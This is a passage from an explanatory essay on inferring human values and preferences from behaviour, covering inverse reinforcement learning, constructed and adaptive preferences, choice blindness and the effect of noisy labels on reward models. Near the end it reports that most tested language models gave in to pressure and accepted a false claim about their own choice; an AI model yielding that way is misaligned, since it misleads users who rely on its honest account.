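An assistant that tried to maximise these rewards would buy cigarettes for the rational smoker and help the weak-willed smoker quit. It would also stop the perverse smoker from smoking, but it would work against her other choices too. If she always drinks tea, it would bring her coffee, because on this account she always picks what is worse for her. For the smoker with no wants, all of the assistant's actions would be equally good. Drawing on an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function that fits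 the smoker's behaviour makes its loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simple explanations does not rule out the perverse smoker or the smoker with no wants. Both seem contrived, and scientists normally use this preference to dismiss contrived explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, called its Kolmogorov complexity.

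Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything the smoker would ever do is a million characters long. No planner-reward pair that fits her can be much shorter, because anyone who had the pair could reproduce her behaviour by running the planner on the reward function. But anyone who has the million-character program can turn it into a pair with an extra line or so:

- For the rational smoker, give a reward of 1 to whatever the program does and 0 to everything else, and let the planner take the higher reward.
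- For the perverse smoker, reverse the sign of the rewards and let the planner take the lower one.
- For the smoker with no wants, set every reward to zero and use the program itself as the planner.

All three pairs are therefore almost as short as an explanation can be, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate. Even the rational smoker is strange in this form, since she likes everything she does and has never made a mistake.

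Simplicity also fails to distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite. We can reverse the sign of the weak-willed smoker's rewards, so that smoking earns 0 and not smoking earns −1. She now wants to smoke. If her planner reverses the signs again before it adds 2 to smoking and takes the higher total, she behaves exactly as before, and her description is only two short instructions longer. A program that looked for the simplest explanation would have almost no basis for choosing the smoker who wants to quit over the one who wants to smoke.

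These results depend on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is a single character. But to do that, they would already have to know the sensible pair. The results hold in any language where "take the larger number" and "reverse the sign" are short instructions. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not make simplicity enough to identify the sensible pair either.

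Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, though they argue for this conjecture without proving it. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The sensible pair would have to specify the strength of every such effect, and people would disagree about many of them. If the conjecture is true, a program that favours simple explanations will reject the sensible pair. If it is false, the sensible pair merely ties with the degenerate ones, so the main result holds in both cases.

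Looking inside the person's head might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and decides to call Bob's bet. She may want to win money and judge from the cards that Bob's hand is weak. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and judge from his confidence that his hand is strong. These aims are opposites, but both lead her to call. If an observer could look inside her head and see that she estimated her chances of winning from the cards and called when they were good, the observer could conclude that she wanted the money. But brain activity is not labelled, so the observer would still have to decide which activity counted as an estimate of her chances.

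### Assumptions that people share

People nevertheless work out what others want all the time. The smoker's sister probably has a good idea whether the smoker means it. Their friends would probably agree with her, and the smoker might too. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* and connect their result to Hume's argument that what ought to be does not follow from what is.

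One explanation for the agreement is that evolution gave people much the same way of understanding one another. If so, engineers can often rely on their own judgement, as they already do. For example, someone building a clickbait filter has to collect headlines that people click on but do not really want to read. Clicks alone cannot show which headlines those are, so the engineer decides. This works well enough where most people would make the same decision, but less well across cultures, since researchers have found that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. There is also little reason to trust the engineer's judgement in situations unlike any that people have faced before.

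A critic could object that the same argument would wrongly show that computers have no files, since a complete physical description of a computer never mentions files and countless absurd ways of dividing up the disk would fit it. This is a fair objection to anyone who concludes that people have no real wants, but Armstrong and Mindermann need only the weaker claim that observation alone does not pick out the right description. People who disagree about what files a computer has can open them and look, but there is no such way to check what the smoker wants.

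Philosophers reached a similar position by asking how anyone could understand a stranger whose language, beliefs and desires were all unknown. Donald Davidson argued that the interpreter has to be *charitable*, assuming that the stranger is mostly right about the world and mostly reasonable, because if a creature's beliefs seemed mostly false and its actions mostly defeated its aims, nobody would have grounds for thinking that it had beliefs and aims at all. In the 1970s, David Lewis proposed a related principle, that an interpreter should, as far as possible, credit people with the beliefs and desires that would make sense for someone with their history.

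The principle of charity rules out the perverse smoker and the smoker with no wants, who on Davidson's view were never serious candidates. It does not settle whether the smoker is rational or weak-willed. If she is rational and likes smoking, her actions make sense but she is misleading her sister. If she is weak-willed, she is honest and wants what most people want, but fails to act on it several times a day. The interpreter has to choose between being charitable to her actions and being charitable to her words. This is the choice that matters when designing an assistant, since few engineers would assume that its users are perverse.

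### Models of known biases

Psychologists know much about the mistakes people make, and a program can use that knowledge. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit, and warn that a model may predict this person's behaviour well without identifying what they value. Their program allows for false beliefs and giving in to temptation, and calculates which combination of wants, beliefs and biases best explains what a person did.

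They model temptation with *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward *d* days away counts for 1/(1 + *d*) of its full value. Suppose a cigarette gives the smoker 4 points of relief now and causes her 10 points of ill health four days later. When she has the packet in her hand, the relief counts for 4 and the harm for 10/5 = 2, so she smokes. When she thinks about a cigarette she might smoke in 20 days, the relief counts for 4/21, or about 0.19, and the harm, now 24 days away, for 10/25 = 0.4, so she plans to refuse it. A single reward function now explains both the smoking and her remark to her sister.

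Evans and colleagues tested their program on a simulated diner who could eat at a doughnut shop or a vegetarian café. The diner chose doughnuts on two days out of three, but sometimes took a route that led past the shop to the café before doing so. A standard program inferred a preference for doughnuts and classed the café visit as random error. Theirs gave a probability of 0.59 that the diner preferred the café. In a separate experiment, 120 people rated possible explanations for similar routes and gave the highest ratings to those based on giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

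This is a modest success, since a probability of 0.59 is not far above an even chance and the 120 people had already seen the diner choose the café twice. The diner was a figure on a grid, with no real wants to check the answers against. The experiment therefore shows that people, like the program, explain such routes by temptation, but it doesn't show that this explanation is right.

The program also makes the normative assumption that the smoker's real preference is the one she has from a distance, and that the one she has with the packet in her hand is a distortion. Most people would agree. But a defender of smoking could reply that she makes her mistake when she plans, because she forgets how good a cigarette is, and nothing in the discounting formula shows that this reply is wrong.

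### How wrong a model can be

No model of human error will ever be exactly right, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to only slightly wrong conclusions. Skalse and Abate studied this for the three most used models. In one, people choose perfectly. In the other two, people's choices are partly random but tend towards better options. One of these two is Boltzmann rationality, in which the number β sets how reliably people choose the best option.

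The model of perfect choice is not robust to any error, while the noisy models are robust to some. For example, if the observer has the wrong β, the inferred rewards are all too large or too small by the same factor, which does not change what the person wants most. But none of the three models is robust to even a slight error in the discount factor or in the chances that actions lead to particular results. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. An error in either of these inputs, however small, can leave the inferred reward function about 0.5 or more from the true one, which they describe as very large.

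Suppose a cigarette gives a smoker 95 points today and takes away 100 tomorrow. If she counts tomorrow's points at 96 per cent of their value, smoking leaves her 1 point worse off by her own reckoning, but at 94 per cent it leaves her 1 point better off. An observer who knew the gains and losses exactly but slightly misjudged her patience would be wrong about whether smoking was worth it to her.

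These results concern the worst case and do not show that typical errors are large. Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the observed behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but they note that their proof relies on people who hardly care about anything, who are presumably rare. Still, all three models assume a constant discount factor, while much psychological research suggests that people discount hyperbolically. An observer who uses the standard models therefore starts with a kind of error for which there is no guarantee that the inferred reward will be accurate. Skalse and Abate recommend checking inferred rewards carefully and perhaps combining them with other sources of data.

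### Watching someone who is still learning

People also make mistakes because they have not yet found out what they like. A smoker who wants to quit may try gum, patches and long walks before she knows which helps. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) found that what an observer can infer from watching someone like her depends on how she learns.

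Suppose the observer can assume only that she has *no regret*, meaning that the average amount she loses by not always choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. Then the observer can learn which option is best for her but, in general, nothing more. If she settles on gum, her later choices don't show whether she prefers patches to walks.

Now suppose that she is noisily rational and that her estimates of each option converge on the truth. She will still sometimes choose the worse options, but the worse an option is, the less often she will choose it. If she settles into choosing gum 60 per cent of the time, patches 30 per cent and walks 10 per cent, and β is 1, then the reward for gum exceeds the reward for patches by ln 2, or about 0.7, and the reward for patches exceeds the reward for walks by ln 3, or about 1.1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer who counts choices in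 this way will recover the rewards, once the observer has fixed their sum. The method depends on her continuing to make mistakes, and an observer would learn less from her choices if she stopped.

Both results assume that she does learn. Some people never do, because they misperceive the results of what they try.

### When watching is not enough

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models users like this. A user repeatedly chooses between options that either succeed or fail, and a program that sees the choices but not the results has to work out whether the user is biased.

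Biechy and colleagues first consider a fixed bias, in which the user misreads a constant share of results. Suppose nicotine gum gets the smoker through half of her cravings, but she remembers half of its failures as successes, so it seems to her to work 75 per cent of the time. She will then choose exactly as an unbiased person would whose gum works 75 per cent of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that no program given only choices can tell these two people apart, however many choices it is given. In their simulations, several kinds of program were given up to 800 choices per user and were right half the time, no better than guessing. A program that was also given data on how often the gum worked did tell the two apart.

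Another mistake is *confirmation bias*, in which users discount bad results more heavily the more they already believe in an option. Such a user can become stuck with a poor option forever. The program can test for this bias by making the option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives it up, while a biased user explains the failures away and carries on. In simulations, the program could reliably tell the two apart after 16 rounds if it dictated which option the user tried, or 27 if it waited for the user to choose.

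These results concern different biases, so they don't show that watching fails and intervening works in general. Nobody has yet shown whether watching alone can reveal confirmation bias, and intervening can fail for a fixed bias. For example, if the smoker sometimes overlooks a success but never mistakes a failure for one, she sees a run of forced failures just as an unbiased person would.

The method also isn't ready to use with real people. All the users were simulated, and Biechy and colleagues say that 16 forced failures in a row would be far too disruptive in practice. They would also prohibit programs from fabricating results, and they want any tests with real users to be low-stakes and done with the users' consent.

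Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still holds when the observer can intervene. Their observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, including any experiment, and still cannot identify the reward function. Experiments can decide between explanations that someone has already judged worth considering. Biechy and colleagues' program succeeds because they allow only two kinds of user, neither of whom is perverse or without wants.

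### Wants that nobody has observed

Even an observer who had solved all of these problems and correctly understood everything a person had ever done would miss most of what that person cares about. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in the bedroom, which most people have never had the chance to show by running away from one. Inferring the values people have not shown from those they have is the *value generalisation problem*, and it becomes more serious as machines become able to bring about events that have never happened before.

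Statistics can help in some areas. Spotify, for example, predicts whether someone will like a band they have never heard by comparing that person with other listeners. But this needs a lot of data about similar cases, and there may be none for a new technology, a new kind of disaster or a very personal decision.

De Font-Reaulx argues that values can be predicted because they explain one another. People do not want scorpions in their bedrooms because they want to stay healthy and avoid pain. Anyone who knows this can work out how a complete stranger feels about scorpions. In de Font-Reaulx's formula, the value of an outcome *o* is

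*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + the sum of Impact(*o*, *x*) over every outcome *x* that *o* affects.

Here *r*(*o*) is how much the person cares about *o* for its own sake. The impact is the difference that *o* makes, according to the person's own beliefs, to the expected value of *x*:

Impact(*o*, *x*) = [*V*(*x*) × P(*x* if *o*) + *V*(not *x*) × P(not *x* if *o*)] − [*V*(*x*) × P(*x* if not *o*) + *V*(not *x*) × P(not *x* if not *o*)].

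In de Font-Reaulx's example, a woman called Miriam gets a flu vaccination. To use invented numbers, suppose having flu is worth −100 to her and not having it is worth 0. She believes her chance of catching it is 4 per cent with the vaccine and 10 per cent without. The vaccine's impact is then −4 − (−10) = 6. If she dislikes the injection itself by 1 point, being vaccinated is worth 6 − 1 = 5 to her. If she were already immune, the impact would be zero and the vaccination would be worth −1.

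The same reasoning works in reverse. An observer who sees Miriam get vaccinated, and knows her beliefs and how much she dislikes injections, can infer that the benefit is worth more than 1 point to her. Since the vaccine reduces her risk by 6 percentage points, flu must be at least 1/0.06, or about 17 points, worse for her than no flu. The observer can then apply what they know about how bad flu is for her to options she has never encountered. If someone invents a painless nasal spray that she believes would reduce her risk to 2 per cent, it would be worth 8 points to her at the original figure of −100, and she should prefer it to the injection.

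An ordinary utility function would record that Miriam values being vaccinated and being free of flu, but not that she values the first because of the second. De Font-Reaulx warns that inverse reinforcement learning can lead to a similar mistake, treating vaccination as something Miriam finds rewarding in itself.

The argument is convincing for scorpions and vaccines, which matter to people mainly because of their effects on health. It is less helpful when people disagree about what matters for its own sake. De Font-Reaulx goes further and denies that human values are irreducibly complex, but the formula only shows how to derive some values from others. It does not provide the *r* terms, and there may be a great many of them.

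The formula also relies on the person's beliefs, which may be false. De Font-Reaulx ends with the example of someone who smokes only because they wrongly think it barely affects their health, and leaves open whether a machine should help them smoke.

Weak will causes a further difficulty, because an observer who misreads one choice can then misjudge others. Suppose a year of smoking gives a woman 5 points of relief, and she believes that it raises her chance of lung disease by one percentage point. A program that assumes she is rational will infer that lung disease is less than 500 points bad for her, since otherwise she would have stopped. If she is weak-willed, the true figure might be 5,000. Now her doctor offers a scan that would reduce her chance of the disease by half a percentage point, but the time and worry involved would be 10 points bad for her. The program values the scan at no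 more than 2.5 points and declines it on her behalf, even though it is worth 25 by her own values.

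## How preferences are formed, and what that does to the data

People often form a preference in response to a question, the options they have, or the people around them, so a record of what someone chose is partly a record of those influences. An observer who doesn't know about them will attribute their effects to the person. A program that separates a smoker's wants from her mistakes assumes instead that she has the wants before anyone observes her.

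### Preferences constructed on the spot

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked students about pairs of bets, each with a fairly safe bet and a riskier one. A safer bet might offer a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, and a riskier one a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Both bets pay a little under $4 on average. The students first chose between the bets in each pair, and later named the lowest price they would accept to sell each one. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students did so in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet.

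No single ranking fits both sets of answers. The usual explanation is that when people name a price, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little, whereas when they choose, they focus more on the chance of winning. Slovic came to call this the *construction of preference*, meaning that people put a preference together when asked rather than retrieving it from memory.

This result has held up well. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit it by paying people according to their answers, but the reversals persisted. These reversals matter for AI because some AI developers ask people to choose between two responses and others ask them to rate responses on a scale, and the two methods may produce different rankings from the same people.

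The evidence on anchoring is more mixed. In a 2003 experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed 55 business students six products. The students wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would pay that price for each product, and then stated the most they would pay. The fifth of the students with the highest digits offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for a fine wine than for an ordinary one. An observer who checked only how each student's prices ranked the products would find little wrong, although an irrelevant number had affected the prices.

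Later experiments have found smaller effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the procedure with ordinary goods in 2012 and found very weak anchoring, and none when people priced lotteries. In 2021 Maniadis and two other co-authors pooled many studies and found a moderate effect on average. Irrelevant numbers probably influence the prices people name, but less reliably than the keyboard result suggests.

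If preferences are constructed, a price or a rating records a person's reaction to one way of asking. An analyst can check how much this matters by asking in several ways. If a student prefers the safer bet whether she is choosing, pricing or rating, the form of the question probably made little difference. If her answers conflict, their average depends on how many questions of each kind the analyst asked.

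### Preferences that adapt to what is available

In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to describe *adaptive preferences*, which people form when, without noticing or deciding to, they stop wanting what they cannot have. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want what is possible, as when a failed pianist sets out to become a good listener.

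Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes malnourished women in a dry region of southern India who had no reliable clean water and apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme taught them that things could be different. Amartya Sen gives a similar example from a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows, although Sen argues that the widows were more deprived.

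On this account, a record of people's behaviour reflects what was available to them. Collecting more of the same data doesn't help, because twenty years of purchases in a village without clean water will contain no purchases of clean water. An observer learns more by watching what people do when their options change, as Nussbaum did.

Critics object that the theory concludes too quickly that people's preferences have changed. The philosopher Harriet Baber argues that many people in such examples are making the best of bad options. A woman who stays with a violent husband because she could not otherwise feed her children may want to leave as much as anyone would, but a record that she stayed would look the same whether or not she wanted to leave. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes warns that the theory makes it easy to dismiss disabled people who say they are content with their lives. People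 can become content with a disability, or with dirty water, by getting used to it. Anyone who accepts the first kind of contentment but discounts the second relies on a view of what is worth wanting, which is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

### The hurried seminarians

Even a firmly held value may have little effect on what someone does in a particular situation. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to another building and record a short talk. Some were to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps a robbery victim after a priest has passed him by, and the others about careers for seminary graduates. An assistant told some students that they were late, sent others straight over, and told the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the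 way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed twice and groaned.

| Students | Offered some help |
|---|---|
| Had a few minutes to spare | 63% (5 of 8) |
| Told to go straight over | 45% (10 of 22) |
| Told they were late | 10% (1 of 10) |
| Speaking about the Good Samaritan | 53% (10 of 19) |
| Speaking about careers | 29% (6 of 21) |

The students' earlier answers to questionnaires about their religious outlook did not predict who would help. Philosophers often cite the experiment to support situationism, which Upton describes as the view that a person's situation predicts and explains what they do better than their character traits do.

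The study was too small to support much of this. The difference between hurried and unhurried students is statistically significant, but the 10 per cent figure is one student out of ten. Darley and Batson also concluded that thinking about the parable did not increase helping. *Good Samaritans in experiments*, an online critique, points out that students who had prepared to speak about the parable were 1.8 times as likely to help, and that this difference fell short of significance because the study was so small. The psychologist Anthony Greenwald had made a similar objection in the 1970s. By a standard calculation, the results are compatible both with no effect and with a rise of fifty percentage points in the rate of helping. The critique therefore also goes too far when it concludes that preparing to speak about the parable did make students more helpful.

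Darley and Batson's interpretation of why the students hurried past is more useful for inferring values from behaviour. A hurried student was on his way to help the experimenter, who was depending on him, so stopping for the man in the doorway meant letting someone else down. Other students said afterwards that they had not realised at the time that the man might need help. Anyone who looked only at who stopped would conclude that nine in ten hurried seminarians cared little about strangers. But some of them were keeping a commitment, as Bonnie was when she stayed at home to babysit, and others never decided whether to help.

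### Whether values cause action

Sociologists disagree about whether values cause behaviour. Talcott Parsons, who dominated American sociology in the middle of the twentieth century, held that members of a society absorb a shared set of abstract values as they grow up. In his account, institutions turn these values into more specific expectations, so people mostly do what they think they should. A record of behaviour would then be largely a record of what a society has taught its members to value.

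Martin and Lembo (2020), in *On the Other Side of Values*, argue that the evidence never fitted the idea that values guide behaviour. In the 1940s, white landowners in the American South earnestly told Gunnar Myrdal how much they valued honesty, but also boasted of cheating black people. Some sociologists respond to such cases by treating values as distant ideals that circumstances or other values can override. Martin and Lembo compare these ideals to proverbs, because there is a proverb to fit whatever a person does, whether he hesitates or leaps. Other sociologists count whatever drives a person's behaviour as a value, and measure values by asking people how much they care about things like ambition, pleasure or national security. Martin and Lembo reply that a rock rolling downhill would have values by this definition, and that these surveys actually measure personality.

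People may mostly use values to justify what they have already done. In 1940 the sociologist C. Wright Mills observed that evidence about motives usually comes after an action, often when someone questions it, and that people give different motives in different company. The habit of giving reasons also varies over time and between classes. The anthropologist Jane Collier found that Spanish villagers in the 1960s explained what they did with a shrug or an appeal to tradition. When she returned in the 1980s, young adults felt they had to explain their actions by their own principles. Studies of child-rearing find that middle-class parents spend more time explaining their reasons to their children, who become better at giving reasons themselves.

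If Martin and Lembo are right, interviews and surveys partly measure how well people can justify themselves. A developer who asked contractors to explain their ratings, and trusted the better explanations more, would give extra weight to educated contractors. They would replace values with *interests*, meaning a person's ties to the particular things she cares about and invests herself in. A mother's interest, for example, would be in her daughter rather than in "family". An observer would then learn more from where she directs her attention and effort than from how important she rates "family" in a survey.

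Their criticism is persuasive for surveys of abstract ideals but weaker for surveys in general. They accept that some simple survey questions about morality predict behaviour well, and they think this is because people can recognise what sort of person they are. Someone who only wants to predict behaviour can use the answers whether or not that explanation is right, and can treat "values" as a convenient description.

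Heinich (2020), in *Ten Proposals on Values*, defends the concept of values while sharing some of these doubts about surveys. In Heinich's view, people learn values through education, much as they learn grammar, and use them to judge things. Calling a film indecent applies a moral value, while calling it a treat applies the value of pleasure. The judgement depends on the person, the thing judged and the context. In Heinich's case studies, experts could not list all the principles they used, so watching them make judgements was more informative than interviewing them. Surveys that ask people how important family is to them mostly collect values that nearly everyone accepts, and miss what people do when those values conflict.

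Heinich also rejects the idea that a value is an illusion because society constructed it or because people fail to live up to it. Schools do not give every child an equal chance, but people still appeal to equality when they call for schools to do better. The same reply applies to Myrdal's landowners. They cheated, but their victims and critics could still hold them to a standard of honesty.

Anthropologists have found that even widely shared values are hard to turn into data. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology describes a Harvard project that studied five neighbouring communities in New Mexico, including Navaho, Zuni and Mormon ones, from 1949 to 1955. The project produced detailed descriptions of each community's values but no way of comparing them. Louis Dumont blamed the lack of an account of how values relate to one another. In his analysis of the Indian caste system, a Brahman ranks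 above a king because purity matters more than power, but in political matters the king comes first. If an analyst pooled judgements from both settings, people following a consistent rule would look inconsistent.

### Two hundred swapped choices

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how well people keep track of their preferences when they do the kind of work used to train AI assistants. The method comes from research on *choice blindness*. In a 2005 experiment, Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps as they happened, and otherwise gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

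Wu recruited 50 people online. Each read 20 pairs of AI-written answers from a public Anthropic dataset and picked the better answer in each pair. After each of ten choices, Wu showed them the chosen answer alone on a new page and asked why they had picked it. On four of these pages, Wu showed the rejected answer instead and told them they had picked it. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, and the other 91 per cent went unnoticed. Thirty-nine of the 50 people missed all four of their swaps.

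One question was why Lucifer is known as the morning star. A participant chose an answer that explained the connection with the planet Venus. Wu then showed the participant the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

| What participants wrote after a swap | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| They pointed out that this was not their choice | 9% |
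| Their reasons fitted the answer they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Their reasons fitted the swapped answer | 21% |
| Their reasons were too vague to tell | 35.5% |

The 91 per cent figure overstates how suggestible people were. They clearly adopted the swapped answer in only about a fifth of cases. In over a third, they gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they seem to have had a preference and not read the new page closely. Two in five participants showed some awareness of the swaps, at the time or in a questionnaire afterwards.

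The study is also small. Wu puts the true rate of unnoticed swaps between 86 and 94 per cent. This range treats the 200 swaps as independent, but each person supplied four of them, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. Language models did much of the sorting of the written explanations, with manual checks. Contractors who label data for a living may be more careful than these participants, and they can often see both answers throughout.

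The result shows that people often fail to recognise a choice they made moments earlier between two unfamiliar texts, which suggests that many of these preferences are weak. It doesn't imply that nine labels in ten are wrong, because developers record the original click and don't swap their contractors' answers. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50, which is more direct evidence that the labels are unreliable.

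A swap can also change what people want. In earlier experiments that Wu cites, people who believed they had chosen a face tended to prefer it later, and people whose political answers had been secretly reversed changed how they intended to vote.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

In a separate experiment, Wu measured how many wrong labels it takes to damage a reward model. Wu reversed the labels on a random 10, 20, 30 or 50 per cent of the full dataset's 160,800 training comparisons and trained two reward models on the results, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. Wu then tested them on comparisons with their labels intact. For the smaller model, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16 per cent of the training labels were wrong. The larger model's gap halved at about 33 per cent.

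Reversing labels only slightly reduced accuracy, the standard measure of quality, which is the share of test pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher score. For the smaller model, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10 per cent of the labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20 per cent and 4.5 points with 30 per cent.

The Bradley-Terry formula explains why. Suppose that people prefer answer A to answer B 75 per cent of the time, which implies a gap of about 1.1 between the scores. If 20 per cent of the labels are reversed at random, the share of labels that favour A falls to

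0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65.

This share implies a gap of ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.6. The gap has shrunk by almost half, but A still has the higher score, and accuracy depends only on which score is higher.

A smaller gap is not always harmful, because if every gap shrank in proportion, a system that picked the highest-scoring answer would make the same picks as before. Wu therefore tested what the damaged models would pick. For each of 200 requests, a language model wrote 64 answers, each damaged reward model picked the one it scored highest, and the undamaged reward model scored the pick. The more labels Wu had reversed, the smaller the benefit over picking at random. With half of them reversed there was no benefit, which was inevitable because reversing half of the labels at random is the same as deciding each one by tossing a coin. More troublingly, the damaged models gave their own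 picks higher scores as the number of answers to pick from grew, so a developer who looked only at those scores would think the system was improving.

The damage also depended on which labels were wrong. Reversing the labels on the 30 per cent of pairs whose answers were hardest to separate nearly destroyed the reward model's ability to tell good answers from bad, while reversing the easiest 30 per cent did much less harm. This would be serious if people's unstable choices are mostly close calls, which is plausible. But Wu's evidence that close calls are the most vulnerable comes from language models acting as judges, not from people.

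Both reward models were much smaller than the ones companies use, and the larger of the two tolerated about twice as many wrong labels. Wu did not train an assistant with the damaged models. The experiment gives developers good reason to check more than accuracy, but it does not show how badly current assistants are affected.

Replacing people with language models may not solve the problem either. Wu calmly told fifteen models that they had chosen the answer they had in fact rejected. Nine almost always objected, and the other six accepted the false claim between 4 and 33 per cent of the time. But when Wu told the models that the other answer was much better and urged them to reconsider, the typical model gave in 91 per cent of the time. Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be harder to sway.

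### Separating noise from settled preferences

Wrong labels have more than one cause. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should find out whether people's answers reflect preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when surveyed again on the same political question. Converse concluded that these people had no opinion but had answered anyway. Survey researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*.

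Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar cases in PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of AI answers. They found 44 cases in which someone had scored identical answers to an identical request at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They sorted these into four groups.

| Group | Cases | Example | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A greeting in reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 | Leave out or give less weight |
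| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
| Measurement error | 4 | An answer that only repeated the request, rated 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, rated 63 and 85 | Use for training |

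The groups are useful because they call for different remedies. Adding raters will average out random answers to "Hello", but it will not help if a question's wording pushes everyone the same way. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various requests were. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

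The counts are less reliable. Ghafouri's team selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the counts do not show that most ratings are non-attitudes. The team also used the content of the request to classify each case, and counted a case as a non-attitude if the content gave no plausible basis for a preference. Their finding that every inconsistency about generic content was a non-attitude is therefore close to true by definition. Some of the changes in rating may also have been reasonable, because people in PRISM rated several answers side by side, and a plain greeting can deserve a different score when the answers next to it are better or worse.

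Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking result has a similar weakness. In PluriHarms, people who rated similar requests more consistently also rated requests as more harmful, by about 13 points on average. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 per cent of requests. They take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. But someone who scores nearly everything close to 100, the top of the scale, will look consistent whatever they think, because their scores have little room to differ. Removing inconsistent raters might therefore remove people with moderate views along with careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether such filtering produces better reward models.

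Ghafouri's team suggest several signs of a settled preference: a person gives the same answer at different times and to different wordings, the answer fits their other attitudes, and it predicts what they do. These tests are sensible, but they miss people who consistently answer a different question from the one asked. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can pass every test of consistency. Their disagreement will look like a difference in values, even though they may just have read the instructions differently.

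### Why a constructed preference can still count

Ghafouri and colleagues see some value in constructed preferences. They accept that someone who picks A over B in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be defensible. A critic could defend constructed preferences more strongly, because knowing that a preference was constructed is not enough to infer how long it will last or whether others should respect it.

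Suppose a doctor asks a man whether he would want a ventilator to keep him alive if he had no prospect of recovery. He has never thought about it. He asks what it would involve, talks to his wife for several weeks, decides against it, and gives the same answer for the next twenty years. He constructed this preference because the doctor asked, but it would be absurd for the hospital to ignore it for that reason. Upbringing is no better a reason to dismiss a preference, since most people owe their convictions to somebody, as a pacifist raised by Quakers may owe hers to her parents.

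One way to tell such preferences from arbitrary ones is to ask whether a person would keep them after learning where they came from. A student who learned that her social security number had raised her offer for a keyboard would probably want to change the offer. The man would have no reason to change his mind if he learned that he first considered the question because a doctor brought it up.

This test works less well for adaptive preferences. Someone who has never known anything better may sincerely endorse her situation even after hearing how she came to accept it. Nussbaum therefore does not rely on endorsement alone, and argues that everyone should have certain opportunities, such as being able to live in good health, whether or not they ask for them. This protects people who have learned to expect too little, but someone has to decide which opportunities to include, and records of people's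 preferences cannot settle that.

In 1993 Slovic and two colleagues concluded that people who conduct surveys should work less like archaeologists uncovering existing preferences and more like architects helping to build sound ones. Wu's similar suggestions for AI developers include asking people how confident they are, checking their choices for consistency, and having them state their criteria before they choose. But these methods give whoever designs the questions influence over the answers, and a system that both asks the questions and learns from the answers may change what its users want.

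Forming a preference also takes time. Christiano's contractors needed only a few seconds to see which clip showed the better backflip, but the man needed several weeks to decide about the ventilator.

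## Values as patterns of perception and labelling

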